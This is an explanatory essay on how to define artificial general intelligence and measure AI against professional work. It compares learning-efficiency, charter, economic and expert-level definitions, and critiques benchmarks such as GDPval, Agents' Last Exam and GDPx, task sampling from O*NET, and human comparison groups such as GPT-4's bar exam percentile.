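In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much practice it had, and how different the new tasks were from the old ones. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's tests, accordingly defines AGI in *ARC-AGI Series* as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. It rejects the automation of valuable work as a measure of intelligence because developers can make a system skilled with enough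 training data, even if it learns inefficiently.

Suppose two systems prepare tax returns equally well, but one learned from ten million returns and the other from only fifty returns. Both get the same result under a professional standard, but the second ranks far higher under Chollet's definition. If the government rewrites the tax code next year, the second system is probably the one to rely on.

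Chollet's ARC-AGI tests consist mostly of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that people have at birth or pick up in early childhood, so schooling or access to a large library should give no advantage. ARC Prize (2025) says that AGI will have arrived when no tasks remain that are easy for people and hard for AI.

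Scores on the puzzles have risen quickly. According to ARC Prize, the best entry in its 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles in the second version, ARC-AGI-2. By April 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 85%. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the competition entry cost only $0.20 per puzzle, but the 24% figure is out of date as a limit on AI.

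It is less clear that the scores measure learning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concludes that the performance of reasoning models still depended on how much relevant knowledge they had absorbed, which led to new kinds of test contamination. Developers could therefore raise these scores too, to some extent, by giving models more of that knowledge. ARC Prize's next version uses interactive tasks. Low scores can also mislead. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged some puzzles without changing their logic and found that models did much worse. The models may have had more trouble reading the grids than working out the rules.

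A definition based on learning also has to specify what counts as learning. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) asks whether fine-tuning (further training on new examples) should count, or even full retraining. If retraining counts, a company could spend six months building a new version of its model and then say the model had learned the job.

A system that learned as fast as a clever 18-year-old and knew about as much would meet Chollet's standard but fail the professional one in nearly every occupation, at least until someone trained it. Conversely, a system trained on the records of every existing profession might do today's work well but be unable to handle a new tax form. Such a system is probably less common than it sounds, because ordinary professional work is full of small surprises. An accountant's new client may have a strange filing system or change the brief halfway through.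 A professional standard that includes long assignments would therefore test a fair amount of learning, even if learning isn't a stated criterion.

### Stronger standards

Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI has to work largely on its own and do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. A system that exactly matched the median professional at every cognitive task would meet the definition of weak AGI but not the charter's, which requires it to do better. A system that needed frequent help from a person would also fail the charter's definition, however good its results were.

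A system could meet the charter's standard without being weak AGI, because the charter doesn't exclude physical work. Suppose manual work makes up 40% of an economy's value and cognitive work the other 60%. Machines that outperformed people at all of the manual work and a fifth of the cognitive work would cover 52% of the total, which is "most", but they would still fail four-fifths of the cognitive work.

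The charter's wording is useful if the concern is what happens to human labour. An employer has little reason to replace people with a system that is only as good and costs the same, but a strong reason if it is better and works alone. The wording is weak as a test because it doesn't specify the tasks or which humans to compare the system with.

Some forecasters ask about an even higher standard, such as Sarma and colleagues, whose definitions include an AI that beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Over the same set of tasks, any system that meets this standard also meets the professional one, because anything better than the best translator is better than the median translator. But many systems could meet only the professional standard. A system as skilled as a competent family doctor, programmer and solicitor would change a great many jobs without exceeding the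 best person in any of those fields.

The best argument for comparing AI with top experts is that some of the most important work depends on them. An AI that matched the median physicist might produce a lot of useful physics without producing a new theory. The median professional is the wrong comparison for judging whether AI could transform science or outmanoeuvre the people trying to control it.

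Top experts are hard to use as a standard, however, because testers would have to identify them, persuade them to take part and pay them. Requiring a system to equal the best person in a sample also creates a standard whose uncertainty is difficult to estimate, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* mentions. Adding one programmer to a sample of 100 will barely move the median, but the maximum could jump if the newcomer is a genius.

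### Economic effects

A fourth kind of definition uses economic results instead of tests. Hendrycks and colleagues note that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Other versions require large-scale replacement of workers or a jump in economic growth.

These definitions have advantages. Customers spend their own money, so winning them over is harder than scoring well on a benchmark, and a developer can't raise its profit by choosing easier questions. Accountants already audit profits, and governments already publish growth figures. Aguilera Briones gives the best defence of definitions based on replacing workers, arguing that society cares about AGI mainly because of what it will do to work, so it makes sense to measure that.

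But earnings are a poor measure of ability. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. An AI system that only chose advertisements could, in principle, earn $100 billion and fail every other professional task. Conversely, if three companies released equally good systems that could do all professional work, competition would push the price down towards the cost of running them. Perhaps none of the three would make $100 billion, even though their customers would benefit enormously.

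Growth also has causes other than AI, and it may appear years after the ability does. An economic definition is therefore of little use as a warning, because a country that waits for unemployment figures before planning will start late.

### Whether the choice of tasks is arbitrary

Critics have two general objections to definitions like weak AGI. One is that every such definition depends on a chosen set of tasks, so no system is simply "general". In Majumdar's argument, an AGI that must solve every problem is impossible, because some problems cannot be solved by any program. The usual example is determining, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If AGI must solve only the problems in some smaller set, the definition depends entirely on which set is chosen.

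This seems right, and a professional standard can accept it. "This system reaches the professional median on 80% of this list" is a clear claim, though a different list would make it a different claim. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues also depends on a list, because someone chose its ten abilities and gave them equal weights. Any measure of learning depends on a similar choice, since a tester has to decide which new skills the system should learn. This dependence is a reason to state the list and justify it. A list of paid work has a decent justification, because people chose the tasks by paying for them long before anyone wanted to test AI on them. But it leaves out a lot that matters, such as bringing up children.

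Majumdar also proves that no computable procedure can certify AGI both soundly (never approving a system that falls short) and completely (never missing one that qualifies). This rules out a program that could inspect any AI system's code and always give the right answer, but testers of weak AGI only want to try one system on a sample of tasks and estimate how likely the result is to be wrong. Driving examiners do the same with people, without having to prove that a driver will never crash.

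The second objection is that human ability isn't general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that evolution made people good at a narrow range of tasks that helped them survive, and that people don't notice the tasks outside that range. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, but who plays poorly compared with an ordinary chess program. They conclude that a definition of "general" intelligence based on humans contradicts itself.

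Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, has argued about this in public with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis considers the brain general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

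Goldfeder and colleagues probably have the stronger argument here, but it does little to weaken a professional standard. The test for weak AGI is whether one system can do the work of both accountants and translators, which doesn't require that either have general minds. Anyone who dislikes the word "general" could call weak AGI "broad professional competence" and run the same tests.

They make two other arguments that bear more directly on the standard. One is that a specialist will beat a generalist with the same limited resources, so the AI that folds proteins shouldn't also fold laundry. This may well be true, but weak AGI only has to match the median professional, and a generalist can do that even if specialist programs beat it at every task. They also admit that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common, as a lot of office work does.

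They also argue that nobody can assess definitions based on performance, because testers would need an endlessly growing list of tasks. They object on this ground to the definition in OpenAI's charter, which appears twice in their table of failed definitions, once as inconsistent and once as impossible to assess. A definition can avoid this problem by fixing its list of tasks on a certain date. The list will become less representative as work changes, but people will still be able to check a forecast about the work of 2025.

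Goldfeder and colleagues would instead measure how quickly a system learns to exceed people at useful tasks, including tasks that people can't do at all. This would count abilities that a professional standard misses, such as predicting a protein's shape by eye, for which there is no median professional to compare the system with. But they leave "useful" undefined and say that others can settle it, and whoever does will have to choose a set of tasks.

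### How well the definitions settle disputes

Aguilera Briones uses five criteria to compare how well definitions could settle a public dispute about whether a system is AGI. A good definition has a clear test, fixes the required breadth in advance, specifies whether the system must act autonomously, sets the standard of comparison, and keeps the same meaning over time.

| Kind of definition | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
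|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performance than humans | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Definitions based on performance come last, but a professional standard need not score as low. Aguilera Briones reconstructed the definition in that row from popular claims that AI is AGI because it does better than humans at cognitive tasks, and it got low marks because those claims are vague. The one-sentence definition of weak AGI would do better on comparison, because it names the median professional, but no better on breadth or stability until someone sets a fixed list of tasks. A fully specified professional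 standard, which would also state whether prompting is allowed, could plausibly get high marks in every column.

The more serious criticism is that the people who claim success often choose the tasks. Aguilera Briones applies each definition to the claim that the AI systems of 2023–25 were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many tasks. Only the loose performance definition could support the claim. The claim failed the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which also refers to a well-educated adult but requires the full range of abilities. The evidence is now old, but two people can still describe the comparison group in the same words and get opposite answers because they use different task lists. A list is more convincing if its author has nothing to gain from the result.

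The marks call for some caution because one person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the scoring. Aguilera Briones says independent raters still need to check the results. For example, the high mark that Levels of AGI received for autonomy seems generous, since its definition doesn't say how much a tester may help the system.

### Choosing a definition for a purpose

A definition that works well for settling disputes can be unsuitable for other purposes. Aguilera Briones notes that safety rules should tolerate some false alarms, because acting late may be far worse than acting early. This makes any definition of AGI a doubtful trigger for them. Hendrycks and colleagues list several dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including systems that can engineer a pandemic pathogen or carry out cyberattacks on power grids. Such a system might fail at ordinary professional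 work like bookkeeping, so regulators worried about pathogens should test directly for the ability to make them.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that jobs policy should respond to observable changes in the labour market, such as displaced workers and higher productivity. Economic measures are the natural choice for deciding when to pay for retraining or change the tax system, since the money should go where the effects are. Researchers who want to improve a system will learn more from a profile of its abilities, or from a test of how fast it learns, than from a list of jobs. Tests of learning are also useful to anyone who wants to know how AI will cope with work that doesn't exist yet. Forecasts about new scientific theories or loss of control should be based on a comparison of AI with the best experts.

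A professional standard is most useful to people who have to plan around what AI will be able to do at work, before the effects appear in the statistics. Examples include a student choosing between law and nursing and a firm deciding whether to rebuild its accounts department. They need to know how much of the work AI can do as well as the people a client would otherwise hire. They don't need to know whether it thinks like a person or beats the best lawyer in the country.

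## Choosing the tasks

Measuring how much paid work AI can do requires a list of tasks to test it on. Getting from "most cognitive tasks" to such a list takes four steps. The tester defines a universe (all the tasks that count), divides it into groups such as occupations or industries, samples tasks from each group, and asks people who do the work whether the sampled tasks resemble their work.

Grouping tasks by field matters because samples are small. Suppose the universe contains 1,000 tasks, 40 of them legal. If a tester draws 50 tasks at random from the whole universe, about one sample in eight will contain no legal tasks. The tester can prevent this by taking two tasks from law and a suitable number from every other field.

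Ideally the tester would also choose tasks at random within each group, because people who choose freely tend to pick tasks that are easy to describe and mark. This is hardly possible with professional work, because nobody keeps a collection of every contract and set of accounts that people worked on last year. Testers have to ask professionals for examples, so the sample depends on what those professionals remember, think suitable and have permission to share.

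### How O*NET divides up work

Tasks are usually chosen from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) started from a release with 18,796 task statements. One statement, listed for both information security engineers and penetration testers, is "Identify security system weaknesses, using penetration tests" (simulated break-ins). For most tasks, O*NET also has ratings of how frequent, important and relevant the task is in the occupation.

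A statement like this can't serve as a test until someone specifies which system to break into, how long the job should take and what the final report should contain. A tester can use O*NET to decide what kinds of task to include, but someone who does the work has to write the actual assignment.

Tasks can also be grouped by activity. Hua and colleagues sorted 12,464 task statements, all from occupations that require at least a medium amount of preparation, into 18 activities that recur across occupations. Analysis is the largest group, with 1,732 statements, and rule enforcement is the smallest, with 30. A tester could use these activities to check that tasks from 44 different occupations aren't all essentially the same spreadsheet exercise. The counts are a poor guide to how people spend their time, though, because one statement may describe five minutes of work and another a month.

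O*NET doesn't mark which tasks are cognitive, so testers often ask instead whether a task is digital, meaning roughly that someone can do it at a computer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which introduced OpenAI's test of professional work, used the language model GPT-4o to label each task as digital or not. The paper scored each task by averaging the task's ratings for frequency, importance and relevance, each as a fraction of its maximum. It counted an occupation as digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the occupation's total score.

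Suppose an occupation has three tasks. The first has a frequency of 3.5 out of 7, an importance of 4 out of 5 and a relevance of 80 out of 100, so its score is the average of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, which is 0.7. The other two score 0.5 and 0.8. If the first two tasks are digital and the third is physical, the digital share is 1.2 out of 2.0, or 60%, which is just enough for the occupation to qualify.

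Registered nurses qualify under this rule, so GDPval includes them. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark that also starts from O*NET, excludes them because so much of their work is physical. Both choices are defensible, but a system that does well on GDPval's nursing tasks has shown only that it can do nurses' desk work. A cut-off for whole occupations also excludes the computer work in mostly physical jobs, such as an electrician's cost estimates. Sorting individual tasks rather than whole occupations would fit the definition of weak AGI better.

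"Digital" is also narrower than "cognitive". Cross-examining a witness and calming an angry parent are cognitive tasks, but people don't usually do them at a computer. If a definition covers only digital tasks, its wording should make that clear, because "most digital tasks" is an easier standard than "most cognitive tasks" if AI is worse at the cognitive tasks that aren't digital.

### GDPval

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, draws its tasks from 44 occupations. To choose them, Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP, and which together make up about three-quarters of it. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs most of its members, then took the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each sector, except in retail, where they took four. People in the 44 occupations together earn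 about $3 trillion a year.

Choosing occupations sector by sector makes the list broad but produces some odd results. In professional services, the smallest of the five occupations by total pay earns $109 billion, while in real estate, concierges made the list with $1.8 billion. General and operations managers, whom the method places in retail, earn $477 billion, about 265 times as much as concierges. Yet the target for every occupation was at least 30 tasks. Whether managers and concierges should count equally is a question of weights. Education isn't one of the nine sectors, so the list has no teachers.

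The task writers had at least four years of experience in their occupations, and 14 on average. Fewer than one in ten applicants were accepted. The writers based each task on work they had done. A task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a legal brief, a care plan or a slide deck. At least three people reviewed each task, including someone from the occupation who judged whether it was representative and whether a colleague could do it with the information provided. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI published 220, five for each occupation.

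Patwardhan and colleagues say that a task takes an expert seven hours on average, though a table in their appendix lists 8.6 hours. A few very long tasks raise the average. The longest takes 605 hours, while half of the tasks take four hours or less.

To grade a task, a professional from the occupation looks at the request and ranks two or more unlabelled products, one of them by a human expert. Each comparison took over an hour. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the AI system's product wins or ties. Two graders who looked at the same product agreed 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when only one of them calls a tie. The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, since models have recognisable styles and the products from xAI's model, Grok, occasionally included its name.

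Scores have risen very fast. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first published results in September 2025 with 47.6%. Aigazine reports 38.8% for GPT-5 and 70.9% for its successor GPT-5.2. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026), it had the top score, 84.9%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* also lists 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, slightly less than the ordinary version, so a gap of two or three points probably doesn't mean much.

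These scores depend on the mix of tasks as well as on the models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of comparisons when the product was plain text, but 45% for spreadsheets and 48% for slide decks. Plain text was a small part of the set. The Decoder suspects that neat layout impressed the graders, which may be right, although Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations. Models also did best on tasks that take an expert under two hours, and steadily worse on longer ones. A test with more long, plain-text tasks could have produced a much lower score with the same models and graders.

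### What a GDPval score leaves open

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their test is limited. Every task is self-contained and ends in a digital product. They excluded tasks that need a lot of tacit knowledge (know-how that people can't easily write down), private personal data, specialised company software or communication with other people. The system gets the full context in the request and has one attempt, with no chance to ask a question or respond to criticism. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sums up the test as "well-specified tasks drawn from selected real-world occupations".

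To see how much the full instructions helped, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints such as where in the files to find a figure or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Newer models may cope better, but the experiment shows that a score can depend on work the task's writer did beforehand. That work can include finding out what a manager wants when they ask for "something on the Q3 numbers", which may be the hardest part of the task.

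The 220 public tasks are also limited in coverage. They involve 26 of the 41 general work activities that Patwardhan and colleagues counted in O*NET, but only 208 of 1,470 specific O*NET tasks (14%). *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) found a similar pattern across many benchmarks, which together covered 85.4% of a classification of skills but 56.5% of a classification of fields of work. One task can use several general skills, such as finding information and analysing data, while belonging to a single narrow occupation. Measuring coverage by broad categories therefore makes almost any sample look more complete.

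The practitioners' check doesn't solve this, because reviewers judged one task at a time. They rated the tasks an average of 4.4 out of 5 for representativeness, but thirty accounting tasks could each be typical and together still omit most of what accountants do. A tester could look for gaps by showing the whole list to accountants who wrote none of it and asking which parts of their month's work are missing.

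### Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, used the same occupational data but grouped occupations with similar computer work and dropped industries whose main work isn't digital, which left 55 subfields. They deliberately avoided choosing fields by economic rank. By their count, GDPval covers only 16 of the 55, but they defined the subfields themselves, so their own benchmark was bound to cover all of them.

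More than 250 professionals contributed projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The AI system works on a virtual computer with the professional software installed. Its tasks include laying out a circuit board and calculating legal fees from a billing register. In most cases, a program checks the result against a hidden reference or a list of precise criteria, so grading doesn't need a panel of experts.

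Automatic checking affects which tasks are included. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of a bad task because there is no objective way to check the result. They prefer asking the system to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the two versions. This is sensible for a test that must run thousands of times, but much professional work is more like designing the game, and a sample selected this way will contain too little of it.

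When Agents' Last Exam launched in June 2026, GPT-5.5 fully completed 24.0% of its public tasks. The model had won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons with human work on GDPval. The tasks in Agents' Last Exam are longer and need specialised software, which probably explains much of the difference. Partly correct work also earns no pass, whereas on GDPval an imperfect product can still beat an imperfect human one. Without a human baseline, nobody can compare the 24% with the median professional's performance.

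By November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 45.9% on 122 public tasks, according to *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a page by Snorkel AI, one of the project's funders. These tasks cover all 55 subfields, but unevenly. Business and finance, computing and mathematics, and health and medicine have 19 tasks each. Law and education have only two each, so a system's score in law can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

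### GDPx and the case against broad samples

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, launched the GDPx benchmark in November 2026. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to build a general benchmark from shares of GDP or from the occupational taxonomy. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where very capable AI pays for itself many times over, so they argue for tracking the progress of the best models in those sectors. GDPx covers 11 fields: chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, AI self-improvement, hardware design, materials science, AI alignment and software engineering. It deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

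SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* site lists 206 tasks from 14 specialist companies. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. In finance and law, nearly every model scored zero. Kan and colleagues note that safety filters limited some models in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so the overall score partly measures what a company allows its model to do.

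On Agents' Last Exam, those three models passed between 42% and 46% of the tasks. The 12% is lower partly because of how the tasks were chosen. Kan and colleagues discuss how difficult it is to write finance or cybersecurity tasks that these models solve less than a fifth of the time, which suggests that they were looking for hard tasks. Hard tasks are good for ranking the best systems, since a test that all of them pass can't separate them. But a score on tasks chosen because AI usually fails them doesn't show what share of financial or legal work AI can do.

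The argument for GDPx fails for weak AGI even if its revenue forecast is right, because the definition requires "most cognitive tasks". A system with a perfect score on GDPx might still be unable to manage a block of flats or process an insurance claim, and far more people do that kind of work than design chips. The argument is a good one for investors, AI companies and anyone choosing a model for chip design, although the forecast it rests on may be wrong.

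Kan and colleagues make a stronger point about GDPval's age. They consider it badly inadequate for today's models, since it dates from a time when AI agents, systems that can work through many steps with software tools, hardly existed. This is a serious problem for finding out which model is best. It matters less for deciding whether AI has reached an ordinary professional level, because a test of that level should become easy once AI reaches it. The more serious problem with GDPval as a test of weak AGI is that it covers a narrow range of work.

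| | GDPval | Agents' Last Exam | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for choosing fields | Total pay, within the largest sectors | Occupational taxonomy, without economic ranking | Where the makers expect AI to be most valuable |
| Fields | 44 occupations | 55 subfields | 11 fields |
| Tasks | 1,320, with 220 public | 1,490 at launch, with 150 public | 206 |
| High score in 2026 | 84.9% wins or ties (April) | 45.9% full passes (November) | 12.0% (November) |
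| Question it suits | How often does AI match an expert on a clearly described piece of well-paid office work? | How many long software-based projects can AI finish, across many fields? | Which AI system is best at very hard work in a few valuable fields? |

None of the three answers the question in the definition of weak AGI. A tester could get closer by grouping tasks by the 55 subfields, asking for task contributions the way GDPval did, and accepting tasks regardless of how hard they are for current AI.

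### What task lists leave out

Some kinds of work are missing from nearly every list, because they are hard to turn into a file that a stranger can grade.

Tacit knowledge is hard to test fairly. An experienced account manager may know that a certain client reads only the first page, or that one director says "urgent" to mean "by Friday". If someone adds this to the instructions to make the task fair, the test no longer measures whether the system could have picked it up.

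Work with other people disappears for a similar reason. Four of the 18 activities in Hua and colleagues' classification are mainly about other people: teaching, representing someone, coordinating and advising. They make up about a fifth of the 12,464 statements, so this work is well represented in O*NET and drops out only when testers use nothing but files. Testers could restore some of it with actors or simulated clients, but the test would be more expensive and less repeatable.

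Benchmarks also include few long projects. A benchmark can include a task that takes an expert two weeks, but it can hardly include a two-year project in which the budget shrinks, a supplier goes bankrupt and the original plan stops making sense. Models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks, so leaving out the longest ones probably makes models look more capable than they are.

Learning on the job is harder to see in a list of tasks, because people mostly learn while doing something else. Only 186 of the 12,464 statements are about keeping up one's own skills. In a typical benchmark, nothing carries over from one task to the next, so a system that remembers corrections has no advantage over one that repeats its mistakes. A tester could give a system a series of related tasks, with feedback between them, and compare its improvement with a new employee's.

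O*NET covers occupations, so it leaves out unpaid work such as planning a family's week or sorting out a dying parent's affairs, even though this work takes a lot of thought. The definition of weak AGI also excludes some of this work, because it compares AI with people who do a task for a living. But the definition doesn't justify leaving out work that some people do for pay and others do unpaid, such as tutoring a child or organising a funeral.

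O*NET also describes American work. A list drawn from it will include American tax returns and medical records, so a system that passes might not be able to do an accountant's work in Brazil.

### Why doing the tasks isn't doing the job

Even a complete list of tasks would not describe a job. Hua and colleagues examined a GDPval task in which the AI system acts as a federal grants manager and has to produce a tool for assessing how risky each applicant is. The graders judge the document, but in a government office someone would also have to get the tool approved, file it and use it in real reviews. Hua and colleagues don't count this as a fault in GDPval, which was not presented as a test of those steps. But a good document does not show that the system can manage grants.

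A task list can also use the same entry, such as "write an evaluation", for work that differs from place to place. An evaluation is easier to write from a prepared dossier than from an archive the writer first has to search, because whoever prepared the dossier has already decided what matters.

Errors build up when tasks depend on each other. If a project has ten steps and a system gets each one right 90% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 35% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and nobody catches them. People make errors too, but part of their job is to notice when last month's figures look wrong and go back to fix them. A system has no opportunity to do this in a test made up of separate tasks.

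Somebody also has to check the work. On the public GDPval tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as an expert, counting only the time each took to do the task. They then assumed that an expert would check GPT-5's work and redo the task whenever it wasn't good enough. An expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to check one, and GPT-5's work beat the expert's 39% of the time. This averaged about 360 minutes per task, only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If 85% of GPT-5's work were good enough to use, the same calculation would give about 175 minutes, a little over twice as fast as working without AI, and checking would take more than half of that time. The calculation leaves out the harm from a disastrous mistake that the expert fails to notice.

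A score on an occupation's tasks could be too low for some jobs in it as well as too high for others, because O*NET lists the tasks of the whole occupation and few people do all of them. For example, a system that is very bad at courtroom argument might still do everything that a lawyer in a contracts department does.

### How published lists age

A public list of tasks becomes less informative once developers have seen it. The simplest problem is leakage. If the tasks and good answers to them get into a model's training data, the model may reproduce an answer it couldn't have worked out. OpenAI has published the requests and reference files for GDPval's 220 public tasks, and Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses the same tasks to rank models that work as agents. Kan and colleagues point out that AI companies still cite GDPval or versions of it when they launch new models, more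 than a year after the tasks were released.

Developers can also train a model for the kinds of task in a well-known benchmark without seeing the answers. They might hire accountants to write thousands of similar assignments. A model that practises on so many tax returns may really get better at them, so this isn't exactly cheating, but its score then rises faster than its ability at work the benchmark leaves out. Sun and colleagues welcome part of this effect because they think a good, widely used test speeds up progress in any field that gets one. If they're right, any list of tasks will gradually become less representative of the work outside it.

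The scores alone can't show how much of GDPval's rise from 13.7% to 84.9% comes from such training. A tester could check by having new professionals write new tasks under the original rules and giving both sets to the same model. If the model did much better on the old tasks, and experts found the two sets equally hard, the difference would roughly measure how much less reliable the old set had become as a test.

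Keeping tasks secret slows the decay. Sun and colleagues published only about a tenth of theirs, and the project plans to release a new public set about every six months while retiring old tasks. The disadvantage, as with any living benchmark, is that the test changes. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page for the first version lists scores of 38.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 34.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On version 1.1, the same models in the same harnesses scored 43.4% and 42.6%. A forecast that some system would pass 40% of Agents' Last Exam could therefore have come true because the task list changed, without any improvement in AI.

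## Choosing whom to compare with and how good is good enough

Once a tester has settled on the tasks, each one needs a comparison group and a pass mark. "The median" doesn't identify a level of skill until someone says whose median it is. Take the task of drafting a will, with invented scores out of 100:

| Comparison group | Median score |
|---|---|
| All adults | 10 |
| Adults who have learned to draft legal documents | 45 |
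| Licensed lawyers | 60 |
| Lawyers who regularly draft wills | 85 |

A system that scores 65 beats the median member of the first three groups, and its developer could truthfully advertise it as better than the median lawyer. But a client would probably get a better will from a firm that handles wills. The "skilled adults" in Levels of AGI are closest to the second group. Weak AGI requires comparison with the fourth group, because many licensed lawyers don't draft wills for a living.

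Even the fourth group is a little vague. Suppose 100 lawyers in a city draft wills. Ten specialists draft 50 a year each, and 90 generalists draft one each. The median lawyer is a generalist, but specialists draft 500 of the 590 wills, so the median will is a specialist's. The definition of weak AGI refers to the median person, which points to the generalist, although someone who drafts one will a year hardly does it for a living. A tester could count only people who have done the task for pay at least ten times in the past year. That threshold is arbitrary, but it would give all testers the same comparison group.

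### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

The best-known dispute about a comparison group concerns the bar exam, which nearly all American lawyers have to pass. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". GPT-4 scored 298 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states use.

Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, challenged the percentile OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*. The exam's organisers publish no percentiles, and he couldn't find an explanation of the figure in OpenAI's report. A chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois does put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score much lower than first-time candidates. Martínez calculated the percentiles of the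 same GPT-4 scores in other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from Illinois charts. The other two are estimates based on national averages and the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. Martínez places GPT-4 at the 48th percentile among candidates who passed in his abstract, and at the 45th in his results. The lower figure fits his other numbers better. On his assumptions, about 30 of every 100 first-time candidates score below 270, the usual pass mark. GPT-4 outscored 62 of the 100, so it outscored 32 of the 70 who passed, or about 46%.

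VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first ran the exam rejected Martínez's conclusion. Nobody disputes that GPT-4 passed, since its score was 28 points above 270, and Martínez got the same multiple-choice score when he repeated that part. But he has the better argument about the percentile, because beating a group of people who have mostly failed once is weak evidence of how a system compares with lawyers. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, he said that first-time candidates were the most accurate comparison, or those who pass if the claim is about actual lawyers.

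Even the last row compares GPT-4 with people who have just passed the bar exam, most of whom have never had a client, and not with practising lawyers. Martínez also points out that candidates gain almost nothing by scoring above the pass mark, so some presumably stop studying once they expect to pass. A lawyer with twenty years' experience might do worse on the exam than a new graduate but far better with a client. On the written part, which most resembles a lawyer's work, GPT-4 was only at the 15th percentile of those who passed.

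### Measuring a human baseline

Unlike exams, which come with thousands of human scores, professional tasks usually come with none, so a tester has to recruit people to do them. Researchers have often done this carelessly. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, describe a claim, based on a single human annotator, that a program had surpassed humans at classifying images. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests of how well AI understands images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

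Whom testers recruit matters even among people with the same job title. METR measures AI progress by how long people take to do the tasks that AI can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), contract programmers took 5 to 18 times as long to fix software problems as the people who maintained the software, who already knew the code. A repair that took a maintainer an hour would be recorded as a task of 5 to 18 hours if testers timed contractors instead. The sensible comparison is with contractors if a company would otherwise hire an outsider, and with maintainers if it wants to replace its own staff.

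The sample also has to be large enough. If a tester recruits six professionals at random, the profession's true median lies between their worst and best scores about 97% of the time, which is an imprecise estimate. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tested three groups of 12 people: high-school students, PhD students and IT engineers. With 12 people, a tester can be about 96% confident that the median lies between the third-lowest and third-highest scores. With 100, the equivalent range runs from the 40th score to the 61st. A small sample is enough to judge a system that scores far above or below everyone in it, but judging one near the middle requires a large sample.

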